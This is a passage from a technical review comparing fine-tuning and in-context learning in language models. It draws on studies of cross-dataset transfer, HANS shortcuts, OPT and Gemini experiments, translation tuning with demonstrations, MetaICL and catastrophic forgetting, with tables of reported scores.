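Their choice of datasets supports a narrower version of this explanation. XSum summaries are one sentence long, while those in CNN/DailyMail run to several. In the paper's example from PeerRead, the "summary" of a research description is actually the article's title. A model that has learned to write single sentences of news will lose points on both CNN/DailyMail and PeerRead. For classification, the researchers converted Yelp's one-to-five-star ratings and STS-B's similarity scores into the two labels used in training. The experiment therefore compared generation tasks in which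 the form of the answer changed with classification tasks in which it stayed the same.

There are at least three other explanations, and they can all be partly right:

- The scoring differs. ROUGE-L penalises every departure from the reference text, while label probabilities do not reveal a change of format.
- The starting model had more to learn in some tasks. Llama-2 was already good at sentiment, and there tuning brought no improvement on shifted data. It brought clear improvements in paraphrase detection and entailment.
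- The learning rate was high. It was four times the rate in a 2026 LoRA study of small medical models described below, and a gentler run might have kept more of the model's ability to write. Any similar damage to the classifiers would have been harder to see.

Changing the labels within a single classification task can separate some of these. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model from 2024, on 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time. Three of their datasets consist of reviews but have different labels. Flipkart reviews are labelled positive, neutral or negative, Amazon reviews have one to five stars, and IMDB reviews are labelled only positive or negative. They used a larger Llama model to check whether each generated answer matched the correct one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

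| Model | Flipkart | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, starting model, zero-shot | 63.55 | 31.80 | 51.45 |
| Tuned on Flipkart | 92.65 | 38.70 | 77.15 |
| Tuned on Amazon | 39.95 | 61.25 | 69.05 |
| Tuned on IMDB | 85.55 | 31.40 | 91.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, untuned, two to five demonstrations | 90.95 | 48.35 | 74.85 |

Transfer became unreliable when the labels were no longer held constant. Tuning on Amazon's star ratings lowered accuracy on Flipkart by nearly 24 points. (Another table in the paper gives the Amazon-tuned model a Flipkart score of 15.85%, which is also a fall, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The IMDB model's apparent success on Flipkart is modest, because about 81% of Flipkart reviews are positive and a model that always answered "positive" would have scored almost as well.

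The last row of the table is the most relevant to choosing between the two methods. An untuned model a third the size, given a few demonstrations, beat every transferred model on Flipkart and Amazon and came within 2.3 points of the best on IMDB. Krishna and colleagues did not give their tuned models demonstrations, which might have taught those models the new labels.

Accuracy depended on the balance of positive and negative training reviews as well as on the labels. When Krishna and colleagues rebalanced the Flipkart training data so that half the reviews were negative, instead of about a fifth, accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.15% to 57.80% with the same labels. The model classified too many film reviews as negative. The researchers think it may have learned to associate length with negative reviews, since these tend to be longer than positive ones on Flipkart.

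Keeping the same labels does not guarantee transfer either. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) tested models trained to decide whether scientific evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Models trained on the SciFact dataset reportedly scored 86–88% on it but only 36–44% on another, HealthVer, in macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. Models trained on HealthVer transferred better, even when both training sets had 1,008 examples. The paper attributes the difference to a pattern in SciFact that lets a model guess the label without weighing the evidence. These figures compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar data, so they do not show that tuning made the models worse.

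*Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes* (2026) does include results from before fine-tuning, for small Qwen3 models trained to recognise what people were doing at home. Models tuned on the MuRAL dataset did about as well on a second dataset, Marble, as models tuned on Marble itself. When the models were tuned on Marble and tested on MuRAL, the smaller one fell from 10.81% to 9.66% and the larger one rose from 12.42% to 16.25%. The paper suggests that a sufficiently rich dataset can prepare a model for other homes. Results were more consistent in *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), where Mistral models tuned to judge how natural a dialogue sounds all beat the untuned model on other dialogue datasets.

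### Summaries and medical texts on newer models

The closest recent counterpart for generation is *Can Smaller LLMs do better?* (Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes, 2025), a study of summarization. It trained adapters (small sets of added weights, as in LoRA) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from 2024. Training used 14 datasets from four fields, with up to 1,000 examples from each, and testing used 100 articles per field from other sources. The table gives ROUGE scores out of 100, averaged over three versions of the measure.

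| Field | Starting model, zero-shot | Starting model, two demonstrations | Best adapter from the same field | Best combination from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 22.65 | 12.14 | 27.46 | 19.67 |
| Medicine | 25.75 | 25.72 | 28.56 | 24.21 |
| Law | 23.60 | 19.85 | 24.11 | 21.46 |
| News | 24.88 | 25.69 | 29.76 | 24.43 |

A single adapter from the same field as the test always improved on the starting model, while adapters from other fields never did. This resembles the split that Yang and colleagues found between similar and shifted datasets. But the results from other fields all come from two or more adapters used together, and combining adapters lowered scores even within a field. Two science adapters together scored 16.98 on science, well below both the single science adapter and the starting model. The change in subject matter is therefore only one possible cause of the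 lower scores.

The best science adapter was trained on summaries of about 23 tokens, even though the reference summaries in the test averaged about 80. So if the form of the answer explains the losses in Yang and colleagues' experiment, length alone probably doesn't account for them.

Afzal and colleagues also measured factual accuracy with FActScore, an automatic metric. In all four fields, the adapter with the best ROUGE score was less accurate by this measure than the starting model was zero-shot. The gap was widest in news, where the adapter scored 89.09% and the starting model 97.68%. People with training in each field also compared the starting model's summaries with those of adapters from other fields. They preferred the adapters' summaries in only 2% of cases in science, 10% in law, 16% in news and 18% in medicine.

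In this study, two demonstrations helped the starting model only in news and nearly halved its ROUGE score in science. The few-shot starting model was therefore easier to beat than it had been for the tuned Llama-2 models, whose starting version needed demonstrations to summarise at all.

Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison using Italian medical texts in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*. They tuned models of one to two billion parameters on several datasets at once and tested them on six held-out datasets. Three had multiple-choice questions, and three involved picking out terms such as diseases or symptoms from clinical notes. The tuned models had no demonstrations, while the same models before tuning had four, along with a program that blocked any output in the wrong format.

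Tuning still raised the average score, from 24.1 to 35.9 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from 33.2 to 39.3 for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 27.6 to 31.4 for a Gemma model that had also trained on raw medical text. Because the starting models could not lose points for badly formed output, the tuned models must have learned more than the format. The improvement was much larger on the datasets used in training, where Qwen3-1.7B rose from 36.8 to 63.9. However, these models were tuned on a mixture of several datasets, so their training data was more varied than that of any Llama-2 model tuned on one.

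## The same examples used for fine-tuning or for prompting

Other researchers have shared Brown and colleagues' worry about narrow tuning data and argued that prompted models transfer better to new data. Yang and colleagues' classifiers did well on shifted datasets, which doesn't fit that view well, and some of the evidence for it came from unequal comparisons. Si and colleagues (2023), for instance, compared GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, with RoBERTa-large, tuned on a full dataset. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters, so it may have transferred better because of prompting or simply because of its size.

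Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same models, using the same few examples for both. They found that the two methods transferred about equally well. In a later experiment with invented facts, prompting did better.

### A dataset built to expose a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on most training examples for the wrong reason. In textual entailment, the second sentence usually follows from the first if it contains no new words. A model can therefore do well by checking for shared words and ignoring the grammar. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data for which this rule works and only 261 for which it fails. About half of the 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle those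 with another shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS in which the rule fails for half the examples. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the doctor, but not that the doctor paid the actor, although both conclusions use only words from the original sentence. A model that relies on shared words accepts both conclusions and scores 50% overall, the same as guessing.

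The researchers tuned BERT, a small Google model from 2018, on MNLI. It did well on MNLI and was almost always right on the HANS pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", its accuracy was 0%. *UNMASK* (2026) still reports a mean accuracy of only 9.5% for BERT tuned in the ordinary way on the word-overlap pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three runs. The training data is at least partly responsible, since McCoy and colleagues reduced the problem by adding HANS-like examples to it.

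### OPT models tuned or prompted with 16 examples

Mosbach and colleagues used OPT, Meta's 2022 family of pretrained models, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They drew 16 examples from RTE or MNLI and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 40 passes. They dropped MNLI's "neutral" label so that both datasets had two answers, and they scored the models by label probabilities. They repeated each test with ten different sets of 16 examples.

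The table shows how many percentage points higher the tuned model scored than the prompted model of the same size on the word-overlap part of HANS, averaged over the ten samples. The result depends on which dataset the researchers used to choose the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training).

| Model size | RTE examples, checkpoint chosen on RTE | RTE examples, checkpoint chosen on HANS | MNLI examples, checkpoint chosen on MNLI | MNLI examples, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
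|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0 | 1 | about 0 | 0 |
| 350M | 1 | 2 | about 0 | 1 |
| 1.3B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7B | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13B | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30B | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting at nearly every model size. Comparing a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one would have made prompting look better, because the prompted 30B model beat the fine-tuned 125M model by 11 points with RTE examples.

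The paper also concludes that fine-tuning beats prompting at 30 billion parameters on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but its figures support this less well. On HANS, the tuned 30B model is ahead of prompting only if HANS is used to choose the checkpoint. Someone with a few labelled examples of the new data could do this, since scores on 50 HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. On the original datasets, with checkpoints chosen using those datasets, the tuned 30B model was 1 point ahead on RTE and 6 points behind on MNLI.

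None of these models did very well on HANS. The prompted 30B model averaged 60.5% with RTE examples and 56.7% with MNLI examples. Based on the differences in the table, the tuned 13B model scored roughly 64% with RTE examples. Prompted models up to 6.7B scored close to 50%, so tuning's large leads in the middle of the table are partly due to prompting hardly working there.

Results also varied widely with the choice of examples. The best of the ten MNLI prompts brought the 30B model to 72.3% on HANS, almost 16 points above its average, and only four of the ten did well. Fine-tuned models varied from sample to sample too, and the HANS scores of some shifted sharply after about 75 training steps.

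With up to 128 training examples, the larger fine-tuned models improved on HANS as well as on the original dataset, while the smallest improved only on the original. Prompting could not use as many examples because OPT accepts at most 2,048 tokens, which is too few for 32 RTE examples. Within that limit, adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help.

LoRA gave results very similar to full fine-tuning. With the Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning on RTE examples gave HANS scores 0 to 8 points higher than prompting at the same model size. The researchers also tried paraphrase detection, but most models did no better than always giving the more common answer. The conclusion that fine-tuning and prompting transfer equally well is therefore based on entailment tasks.

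### New facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the methods on invented facts. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the facts either through fine-tuning or in its prompt. They then tested it on statements that followed from the facts but appeared nowhere in the training text. Most of the datasets used nonsense words, so the model could not already know the answers. There were three main kinds of inference:

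- **Reversals.** The model learns that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and has to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it has to conclude that all troff are yomp.
- **Category holdouts.** The model learns only which larger category something belongs to, and has to infer the rest from facts about that category.

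The biggest difference came from a dataset of fictional celebrities that Berglund and colleagues had created to study reversals. For the celebrities in the test, the training text always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and four possible names. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt but almost never right after fine-tuning, although guessing would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model kept choosing other names that it had learned to produce in training, so its near-zero score reflects a bias toward those names as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

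Prompting had a smaller advantage on the nonsense reversals. The unfamiliar words may partly explain this, because replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the prompted model considerably worse.

A larger dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Prompting was clearly better than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms, even though the prompt contained only an eighth of the articles. The model had trouble with longer prompts, and the articles repeated some facts. Category holdouts were hard for both methods, and prompting was barely better. The fine-tuned model could do some reversals, perhaps because related facts elsewhere in the articles pointed to the same answer. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting was worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

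One preliminary experiment was closer to ordinary few-shot prompting. The model had to use example inputs and outputs to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting generally scored higher than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more hardly changed the score from prompting, but steadily improved the score from fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues had likewise found that fine-tuning benefited more from extra data.

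### Adding inferences to the tuning data

If a model can draw these inferences from its prompt, it can also write them down for use in training. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the full training set and had it work out what each document implied in combination with the others. They then fine-tuned on both the original text and the new statements.

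This brought the tuned model close to the prompted one on the celebrity reversals, and often above it on the dataset of categories. The tuned model did better even on questions that only reworded a training fact. The method takes more computation before training, but later prompts don't need to include the documents.

The method improves results only on the facts it is applied to. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of facts but added inferences for only one. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that even on the first set, some of the gains came from added statements that exactly matched the test questions.

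They had more success training the model to reason at length before answering, so that it recalled and combined facts as it went. They rewarded correct answers on one set of facts, and the skill carried over to the other. But the model still did much worse than prompting on reversals where no other fact could lead it to the answer. It could propose a name and try to check it against what it remembered, but could not do so reliably.

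### Why the two comparisons differ

The 16 examples in the OPT experiment mostly show the model which task to do and how to answer. A model that can already judge entailment needs little else from them. In the Gemini experiment, the examples contain the facts that the answer depends on. A prompted model can read a fact and reverse it, whereas a fine-tuned model has to retrieve it from a different cue than the one it was trained on. Lampinen and colleagues note that they went beyond the input–output tasks of earlier comparisons, including the one by Mosbach and colleagues.

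The models differ too. The OPT models had only been pretrained, and most of them made poor use of prompts, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash had been instruction-tuned and could read long documents. Prompting worked less well with the smaller Gemini model, which suggests that the choice of model matters, but nobody has run both sets of tests on the same models.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that allows for both results. If all the examples fit in the prompt, fine-tuning on them cannot supply information that the prompted model lacks. So if the fine-tuned model does better on new inputs from the same task, the prompted model must be failing to use part of its prompt, and the resulting loss is at least as large as the fine-tuned model's lead. Prompting is certain to do better if its gain exceeds the sum of what the change in weights could store and an allowance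 for correcting the model's initial expectations.

The 2.7B OPT model fits the first case. On RTE itself, it scored 8 points higher after fine-tuning on 16 examples than with the same examples in its prompt. The argument is about information rather than accuracy, though, and it depends on the examples and test questions coming from the same source, so it applies only loosely to HANS.

Mosbach and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues both compared a prompted starting model with a tuned model that had no demonstrations in its prompt. Neither group tested a tuned model with demonstrations, so their results cannot show whether tuning damaged in-context learning. Chaudhry and colleagues guarded against such damage by mixing the model's original instruction and reasoning data into all their fine-tuning.

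Both comparisons still help in interpreting the direct tests. The OPT results make it harder to attribute poor transfer to fine-tuning itself, and they show that the choice of examples alone may produce a ten-point difference between two few-shot scores. The Gemini results show that if a tuned model does become worse at using its prompt, it loses a way of reasoning about new facts that ordinary fine-tuning does not replace.

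### Comparisons from 2026

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that natural-language datasets are too loosely defined for a fair comparison and may have been in the models' pretraining data. They instead used artificial languages, made up of strings of symbols that follow fixed grammar rules. They gave 18 pretrained models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the same strings either as fine-tuning data or in a prompt. A model did well if it assigned higher probabilities to new valid strings than to strings with one symbol added, removed or changed.

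Fine-tuning worked better than prompting for most models on the language used in the examples. After enough fine-tuning, every model could tell valid strings from invalid ones almost perfectly, while results with prompting varied widely between models. The researchers then created related languages by changing between one and five grammar rules. The two methods worked about equally well on these languages, and both succeeded only on the one closest to the original.

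This agrees with the similar transfer found in the OPT experiment. But in a repeat on MNLI, fine-tuning did better than prompting, both on the kinds of text used in the examples and on other kinds. Ghosh and colleagues doubt that the different kinds of MNLI text are really different distributions. They recommend prompting for unfamiliar languages because it leaves the model's general abilities intact, but their experiments did not measure whether fine-tuning harmed those abilities.

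In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far learning from an example extends, using 64 programming problems with Python solutions. They either fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the solutions or put one solved problem in its prompt, then tested it on problems increasingly unlike the originals. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed all of a problem's tests.

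| Model | Original problem | Same problem, solved in C++ | Same problem, new story | Different problem of the same type | Unpaired problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Prompted with the paired problem | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 69 | 44 | 29 | 18 | 20 |

The two methods were about equally good at reproducing the original solutions. When the researchers kept the underlying problem but changed the story around it, the prompted model still solved 63%, while the fine-tuned model did no better than the starting model. Both methods lowered performance on different problems, and prompting lowered it more. On unpaired problems, prompting cut the score by more than half, while fine-tuning cut it by 2 points.

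The researchers gave the prompted model a large advantage by choosing the solved problem that matched each test. With a randomly chosen problem, it scored 21% on the retold problems, below the starting model's 29%. Reinforcement learning, which trained the model on its own attempts at the same 64 problems, raised the scores in all five columns.

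## Translation models tuned with and without demonstrations

A translation model tuned on general text may lack the terms a law firm or a hospital uses. Translators can supply them without another training run by including a few translated sentences from that field in the prompt as demonstrations. Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, tested whether tuned models still benefit from demonstrations. After ordinary fine-tuning, demonstrations usually made translations slightly worse. This decline disappeared when the training prompts also contained demonstrations.

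### LLaMA tuned on general text

Alves and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B, pretrained models that Meta released in 2023, to translate between English and Dutch, French, German, Portuguese and Russian. They used 250,000 sentence pairs for each of the ten directions, drawn from general sources such as parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and web pages.

The 7B model translated about as well after LoRA tuning, which trained 134 million parameters, as after full fine-tuning of all 6.7 billion weights. After tuning on as few as 2,000 examples, the model translated better without demonstrations than the starting model did with five.

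The general test set was Flores-200. The specialised tests covered medical texts, law, COVID-19 information (TICO-19) and customer chats. Each model translated every sentence twice, once zero-shot and once with five demonstrations drawn at random from the same test's development data. The main metric was COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. The table gives COMET scores out of 100 for the 7B model, averaged over the language directions in each test.

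| Test | Ordinary tuning, zero-shot | Ordinary tuning, five demonstrations | Tuned with demonstrations, zero-shot | Tuned with demonstrations, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores-200 (general) | 86.19 | 86.08 | 86.49 | 86.56 |
| Medical | 81.85 | 81.39 | 82.16 | 82.18 |
| Law | 82.47 | 81.01 | 82.91 | 83.04 |
| TICO-19 | 82.66 | 82.29 | 82.82 | 82.88 |
| Chat | 86.27 | 85.93 | 86.57 | 86.87 |

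Alves and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning degrades few-shot performance, but on Flores-200 it reduced the gain from demonstrations, not the average few-shot score. The starting model averaged 78.43 zero-shot and 85.70 with five demonstrations, a gain of 7.3 points. After ordinary tuning, the gain was −0.1, but the few-shot score had risen to 86.08. This score was higher than the starting model's in eight of the ten directions and very slightly lower in the two involving Dutch.

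Before tuning, demonstrations helped mainly with translation out of English, where they raised the model's average score from 70.9 to 84.1. They added only 1.3 points in translation into English. Tuning taught the model to translate out of English without demonstrations, which made much of the original gain redundant.

Redundancy can't explain why demonstrations lowered scores in the specialised fields, where they should have been most useful. With the 7B model, scores fell in eight of the nine combinations of field and translation direction. The paper gives no scores for untuned LLaMA in these fields, so it doesn't show whether that model would have translated better with the same five sentences.

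Five demonstrations harmed the 13B model's translations much less. They lowered its score on law by 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the 7B model, and raised its score on English–French chat by 0.7. COMET and BLEU sometimes moved in opposite directions. On English–French TICO-19, demonstrations lowered the 13B model's COMET score by 0.1 but raised its BLEU score from 34.2 to 36.5.

### How demonstrations help and mislead

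Individual translations changed far more than the averages. One test sentence reported racist abuse of Chinese and other Asian people in Britain and the United States. The ordinarily tuned 7B model translated it well into Portuguese without demonstrations, but when given five demonstrations it wrote that secondary schools in Turkmenistan had extended their holidays on 6 April.

Alves and colleagues counted a hallucination whenever a sentence's translation scored above 30 BLEU without demonstrations and below 3 with them. By this measure, the ordinarily tuned 7B model hallucinated on 0.12% of Flores-200 sentences, 1.09% of medical ones and 2.70% of legal ones. The models often copied text from the prompt, either the source sentence or a demonstration. A few very bad translations could explain much of the fall in the averages. For example, if each hallucination on legal text lowered that sentence's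 score by 40 COMET points, hallucinations would account for about 1.1 points of the 1.5-point drop in the legal average.

Demonstrations also corrected some of the same model's errors. For example, without demonstrations the model returned "May I take your order number please?" unchanged when asked to translate it into German, but with them it produced German with a small grammatical mistake.

### Demonstrations in the training prompts

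The remedy, which Yang and colleagues also tried on summarisation, was to put demonstrations before each training example. Here there were between zero and five, chosen at random. As the table shows, the resulting 7B model did at least as well on every test as the one tuned without demonstrations, whether or not the test prompt included any. Its hallucination rate on law fell from 2.70% to 0.05%.

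In one German legal sentence, "GVO" stands for genetically modified organisms. The model tuned with demonstrations left "GVO" untranslated when prompted zero-shot, but with five demonstrations in the prompt, it wrote "GMOs" and matched the reference translation exactly.

Despite such successes, five demonstrations added on average only 0.02 points on medical texts, 0.13 on law and 0.30 on chat, even after tuning with demonstrations. This tuning mostly stopped demonstrations from lowering scores. It also didn't always give the best few-shot score. On English–French chat with five demonstrations, the 13B model scored 88.18 after ordinary tuning and 86.86 after tuning with demonstrations.

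The random choice of training demonstrations may explain the small gains. A random sentence pair seldom contains a term that helps translate the next sentence, so training does little to teach the model to use such terms. This fits the finding by Malu and colleagues that models trained with random demonstrations made little use of close matches in the prompt.

### What more parallel text takes away

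In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) directly compared tuned models with their starting models in specialised fields. They tuned LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters and two Falcon models on parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The text covered translation from German, Russian and Chinese into English, and from English into each of them. One dataset contained up to 89,000 professionally translated news sentences, and the other up to 1.4 million pairs from the web.

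General zero-shot translation improved, but several other abilities declined:

- **Technical translation with demonstrations.** The prompt contained the five most similar sentence pairs the researchers could find. In most cases, scores began to fall after only 18,000 training pairs. LLaMA-7B dropped from 83.08 to 82.34 COMET on English–Russian TICO-19.
- **Formality.** German has formal and informal words for "you", and five demonstrations showed the model which to use. LLaMA-7B's accuracy with informal German fell from 98.2% to 86.2% after 18,000 pairs. The news text used for training was mostly formal, which probably made this worse.
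- **Use of earlier sentences.** A German or Russian pronoun for an object can look like "he" or "she", and only the context shows that English needs "it". Falcon-40B's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%.

All three declines tended to grow with the amount of training data. The correlation was weakest for technical translation (−0.27 with the news data, compared with −0.46 for formality and −0.55 for context). Web text, which covers more subjects, damaged technical translation more gradually than news did. Translations of idioms held steady or improved, perhaps because even the largest LLaMA model had not been very good at them.

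The technical results show a fall in the few-shot score itself, unlike the Flores-200 results. However, Stap and colleagues report no zero-shot scores in these fields, so the models may have become worse either at using demonstrations or at technical language in general.

To remedy this, they mixed ordinary text in one language into the training data. They tuned LLaMA-7B on 89,000 sentence pairs and 89,000 passages of news commentary, which they kept as whole paragraphs to resemble pretraining text. They compared this model with models trained on 89,000 or 178,000 sentence pairs alone.

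Tuning on the mixture gave the best general translation, with an average COMET score of 81.82, compared with 81.45 for the larger parallel dataset and 79.03 before tuning. It also preserved most of the other abilities. Formality accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points, compared with up to 19.8 after tuning on parallel text alone. On Russian–English context, the largest loss was 3.5 points, down from 7.5. In law and medicine, few-shot scores stayed close to the starting model's.

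Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the few-shot score on English–Chinese TICO-19 by 0.9 points over the starting model, but fine-tuning with 178,000 sentence pairs lowered it by 2.2 points. LLaMA's pretraining data contained very little Chinese, so the extra text may have improved the model's Chinese more than its use of demonstrations.

### Training on many tasks

Tuning with demonstrations was already in use before 2023. *MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) used it to make a small model better at in-context learning. The researchers started from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 770 million parameters, and used 142 datasets covering classification, question answering, entailment and paraphrase detection.

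Each training step picks one task at random and draws k + 1 examples from it. The model sees the first k with their answers, followed by the last input, and training raises the probability

p(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁).

In this experiment, k was 16. The prompts contained no instructions, so the model usually had to work out the task from the examples. The researchers then gave it 16 demonstrations of tasks it had never trained on. For comparison, they trained another model on the same tasks without demonstrations and tested it zero-shot. The table gives average scores in per cent, using macro-F1 for classification and accuracy for other tasks.

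| Test tasks | Training tasks | Starting model, 16 demonstrations | Many-task tuning, zero-shot | MetaICL, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks with small datasets | 61 tasks with large datasets | 38.2 | 35.6 | 43.3 |
| Entailment | Other kinds | 34.0 | 40.7 | 49.0 |
| Classification | Other kinds | 37.4 | 36.8 | 38.1 |
| Question answering | Other kinds | 40.1 | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase detection | Other kinds | 33.7 | 30.6 | 33.1 |

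MetaICL improved few-shot performance on most of the unfamiliar tasks, whereas single-task tuning often damages it. But it fell slightly below the starting model on question answering and paraphrase detection when training included no tasks of that kind. A variant that predicts the input from the label, instead of the label from the input, beat the same method without tuning in all seven settings. All the tests used label probabilities, so they would not reveal format specialisation.

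The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. Min and colleagues trained one model on 13 varied tasks and another on 13 that covered only sentiment, topics and hate speech. With demonstrations, the model trained on varied tasks scored 45.6% on new tasks. The other model scored 38.8%, barely above the untuned model's 38.2%.

A simple model of prediction helps explain why. Write D for the demonstrations and t for the task they come from. If D serves only to identify the task, then

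p(y | x, D) = Σₜ p(t | x, D) · p(y | x, t).

When all the training data comes from one task, the model can assign that task a probability of 1 without looking at D. It can learn everything it needs through the second factor, and nothing in training rewards it for reading the demonstrations. When the data mixes many tasks, the same review might call for a sentiment label or a topic. A model that ignores D will then often give the wrong kind of answer, so training preserves or strengthens its use of the prompt. Thirteen similar tasks create less of this pressure than thirteen varied ones. (A later section gives a mathematical account of how tuning on one task can damage in-context learning.)

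This also fits the finding that demonstrations didn't help when mT5 was trained on RTE. Translation differs because demonstrations can show which terms and style to use even when the task is already clear.

Training on many tasks can still damage other abilities. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, tuned T5-Large on 619 tasks and tested it on 93 tasks from other categories. Its in-context learning improved throughout training. But when they fine-tuned the model further on up to 40 examples of a new task, it learned less well than it had before the 619-task tuning.

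The two abilities were nonetheless related. The tuned model tended to do well with demonstrations on the same tasks it learned well from five fine-tuning examples (a correlation of 0.94). Differences in task difficulty would produce such a correlation by themselves. Better evidence comes from comparing two models, one trained on at most 50 examples per task and the other on at most 5,000. On tasks where one model learned better from fine-tuning than the other, it also tended to do better with demonstrations (a correlation of 0.71).

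Both abilities were better with fewer examples per task. Ten per task, or 6,190 in all, were enough for strong in-context learning. Adding one step of training on pretraining text for every three steps on the tasks also improved both abilities. That text contained no demonstrations, so Mueller and colleagues suggest that in-context learning depends partly on general knowledge from pretraining, which the extra text helps preserve. The same explanation could apply to the monolingual text in the translation experiments.

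### Translation work from 2025 and 2026

Developers of translation models have since adopted broader training mixtures. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Tower+* that two specialised translation models, ALMA-R and GemmaX, scored below 0.2% on the instruction-following test IFEval, while the general-purpose Gemma 2 9B scored 66.9%. For their own models, they made translation only about 22% of the supervised tuning data and filled the rest with tasks such as mathematics, coding and question answering. They then trained the models further on preferences and on answers that a program could check, so the mixture alone doesn't account for their models' results.

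Tuning on some language pairs can also worsen translation between others. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) used LoRA to tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct on translation between English and five other languages. They asked it to translate between those five, for example from German to Czech. It wrote in the correct language only 22.1% of the time, down from 85.1%, and its COMET score fell from 63.8 to 57.2. During training, it had translated German only into English, and it kept doing so. With instructions written in the target language, it used the correct language 82.0% of the time, and its COMET score was 70.9, well above the starting model's.

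In other experiments, forgetting grew with the amount of training data and was worse in smaller models. LoRA did not clearly reduce forgetting compared with full fine-tuning.

Protecting a model's general abilities does not necessarily protect its flexibility as a translator. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs and tested whether it still followed instructions about formality, grammatical gender and length. One of their methods, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated importance for general tasks.

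| Model | Translation (COMET) | General tests | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Added examples, same prompts as the test | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| Added examples, different prompts | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved translation by one point but more than halved the score on translation instructions. Elastic weight consolidation preserved most of the model's general abilities but did little to protect the score on these instructions. Scholz and colleagues suspect that translation training keeps changing the weights that control style, though they did not measure those changes.

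The added examples were 800 general ones and 1,600 for formality and gender instructions. They worked only when the training prompts matched the test prompts. Training on one instruction also did not preserve the model's ability to follow others. With gender examples but no formality examples, accuracy was 77.9% on gender, compared with 17.8% after ordinary tuning, but 53.7% on formality, compared with 56.1%.

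Scholz and colleagues, like Liu and Niehues, tested their models zero-shot, so both sets of results concern instructions, not demonstrations. *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation* (2026) explicitly trains a model to use demonstrations. A teacher model picks out fragments of retrieved translations that match the new sentence, and a student model learns to list those fragments before it translates.

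## How the choice of demonstrations changes the result

In the translation experiments, even demonstrations from the right specialised field could lower a tuned model's scores slightly, and the drop depended partly on which sentences were in the prompt. A poor choice of demonstrations can lower a score as much as fine-tuning does. In every few-shot test, the tester has to decide whether to take demonstrations from the tuning dataset, the test dataset or a third one, and whether to pick them at random or by similarity to the query.

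### Random and similar demonstrations

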